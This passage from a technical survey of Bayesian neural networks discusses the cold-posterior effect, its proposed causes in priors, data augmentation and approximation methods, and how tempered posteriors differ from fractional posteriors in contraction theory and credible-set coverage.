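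Guarantees for posterior sampling are easier to obtain in generalised linear models, because the posterior concentrates in a region where the log likelihood is strongly concave. *Polynomial time guarantees for sampling based posterior inference* (2022) uses this property. A ReLU network has no such region around the generating weights, because its likelihood is constant along the rescaling ridges.

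### The cold-posterior effect

Practical experiments have raised doubts about the ordinary posterior itself. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied posteriors of the form

$$\Pi_T(\theta\mid\text{data})\propto\{\text{likelihood}(\theta)\times\text{prior}(\theta)\}^{1/T}.$$

The ordinary posterior has temperature $T = 1$, and lower temperatures concentrate it around its modes. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network predicted much better at temperatures below 1/10. It did worse than a single conventionally trained network at $T = 1$ but better at $T=10^{-4}$. A text classifier for film reviews performed best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

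Inaccurate sampling could have caused this, so Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial data drawn from the prior. The two samplers gave very similar results, and both predicted best at T = 1. The effect therefore seems to occur only when the model doesn't match the data, at least when the sampler is accurate.

The prior is one possible cause of the cold posterior effect. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reports that heavy-tailed priors remove the effect in fully connected networks. In residual networks, correlated Gaussian priors improved predictions but slightly strengthened the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) treats the effect as a sign of underfitting, which an overly narrow prior can cause. Other proposed causes are data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and a likelihood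 that ignores how carefully people selected the images and labels. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that none of these causes fully explains the effect.

The cold posterior effect also depends on the approximation method. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student priors under seven approximation methods on three image data sets, without data augmentation. The prior made little difference. The effect was pronounced for mean-field approximations, which can keep the contraction rate and still misstate the posterior spread, and weaker for methods that train several interacting networks. These experiments used convolutional networks with fixed prior scales, so they do not contradict the earlier finding for fully connected networks.

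### Powers above and below one

Cold posteriors raise both the likelihood and the prior to a power 1/T above 1, whereas the fractional posteriors in the theorems raise only the likelihood to a power η below 1. For a Gaussian prior, T = 1/10 is equivalent to counting every observation ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

This difference matters when the prior is too strong. Under Kong and Kim's prior on the width, adding a second unit per layer lowered the log prior by 1.5 million, while it could raise the log likelihood by at most 500,000. Cooling multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so it never makes the wider network preferable, whereas raising only the likelihood to a power above 3 could do so.

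The fractional proof cannot extend to powers above 1. It requires the mean of the η-th power of the likelihood ratio to shrink with distance from the truth, but for η = 2 this mean is $\exp\{n\|f-f_0\|_n^2\}$, which grows. This is a limitation of the proof, since in the one-parameter model the posterior contracts for any fixed power. The theorems also assume a correct likelihood and allow large constants, so poor posterior predictions on real images at a given n do not contradict them.

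Based on the experiments with heavy-tailed priors, Castillo and Egels suggest that the choice of η has little effect on prediction under their own prior. Those experiments varied powers above 1 and used much larger prior scales, so they support this only indirectly.

Lowering the temperature can improve prediction while worsening coverage. In the one-parameter model, T = 1/10 shortens a 95 percent interval to about a third of its length, so it covers the truth only 46 percent of the time. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling improved the calibration of predicted class probabilities, but calibration compares those probabilities with how often the predicted labels are right. It does not measure how often a credible set contains the unknown function.
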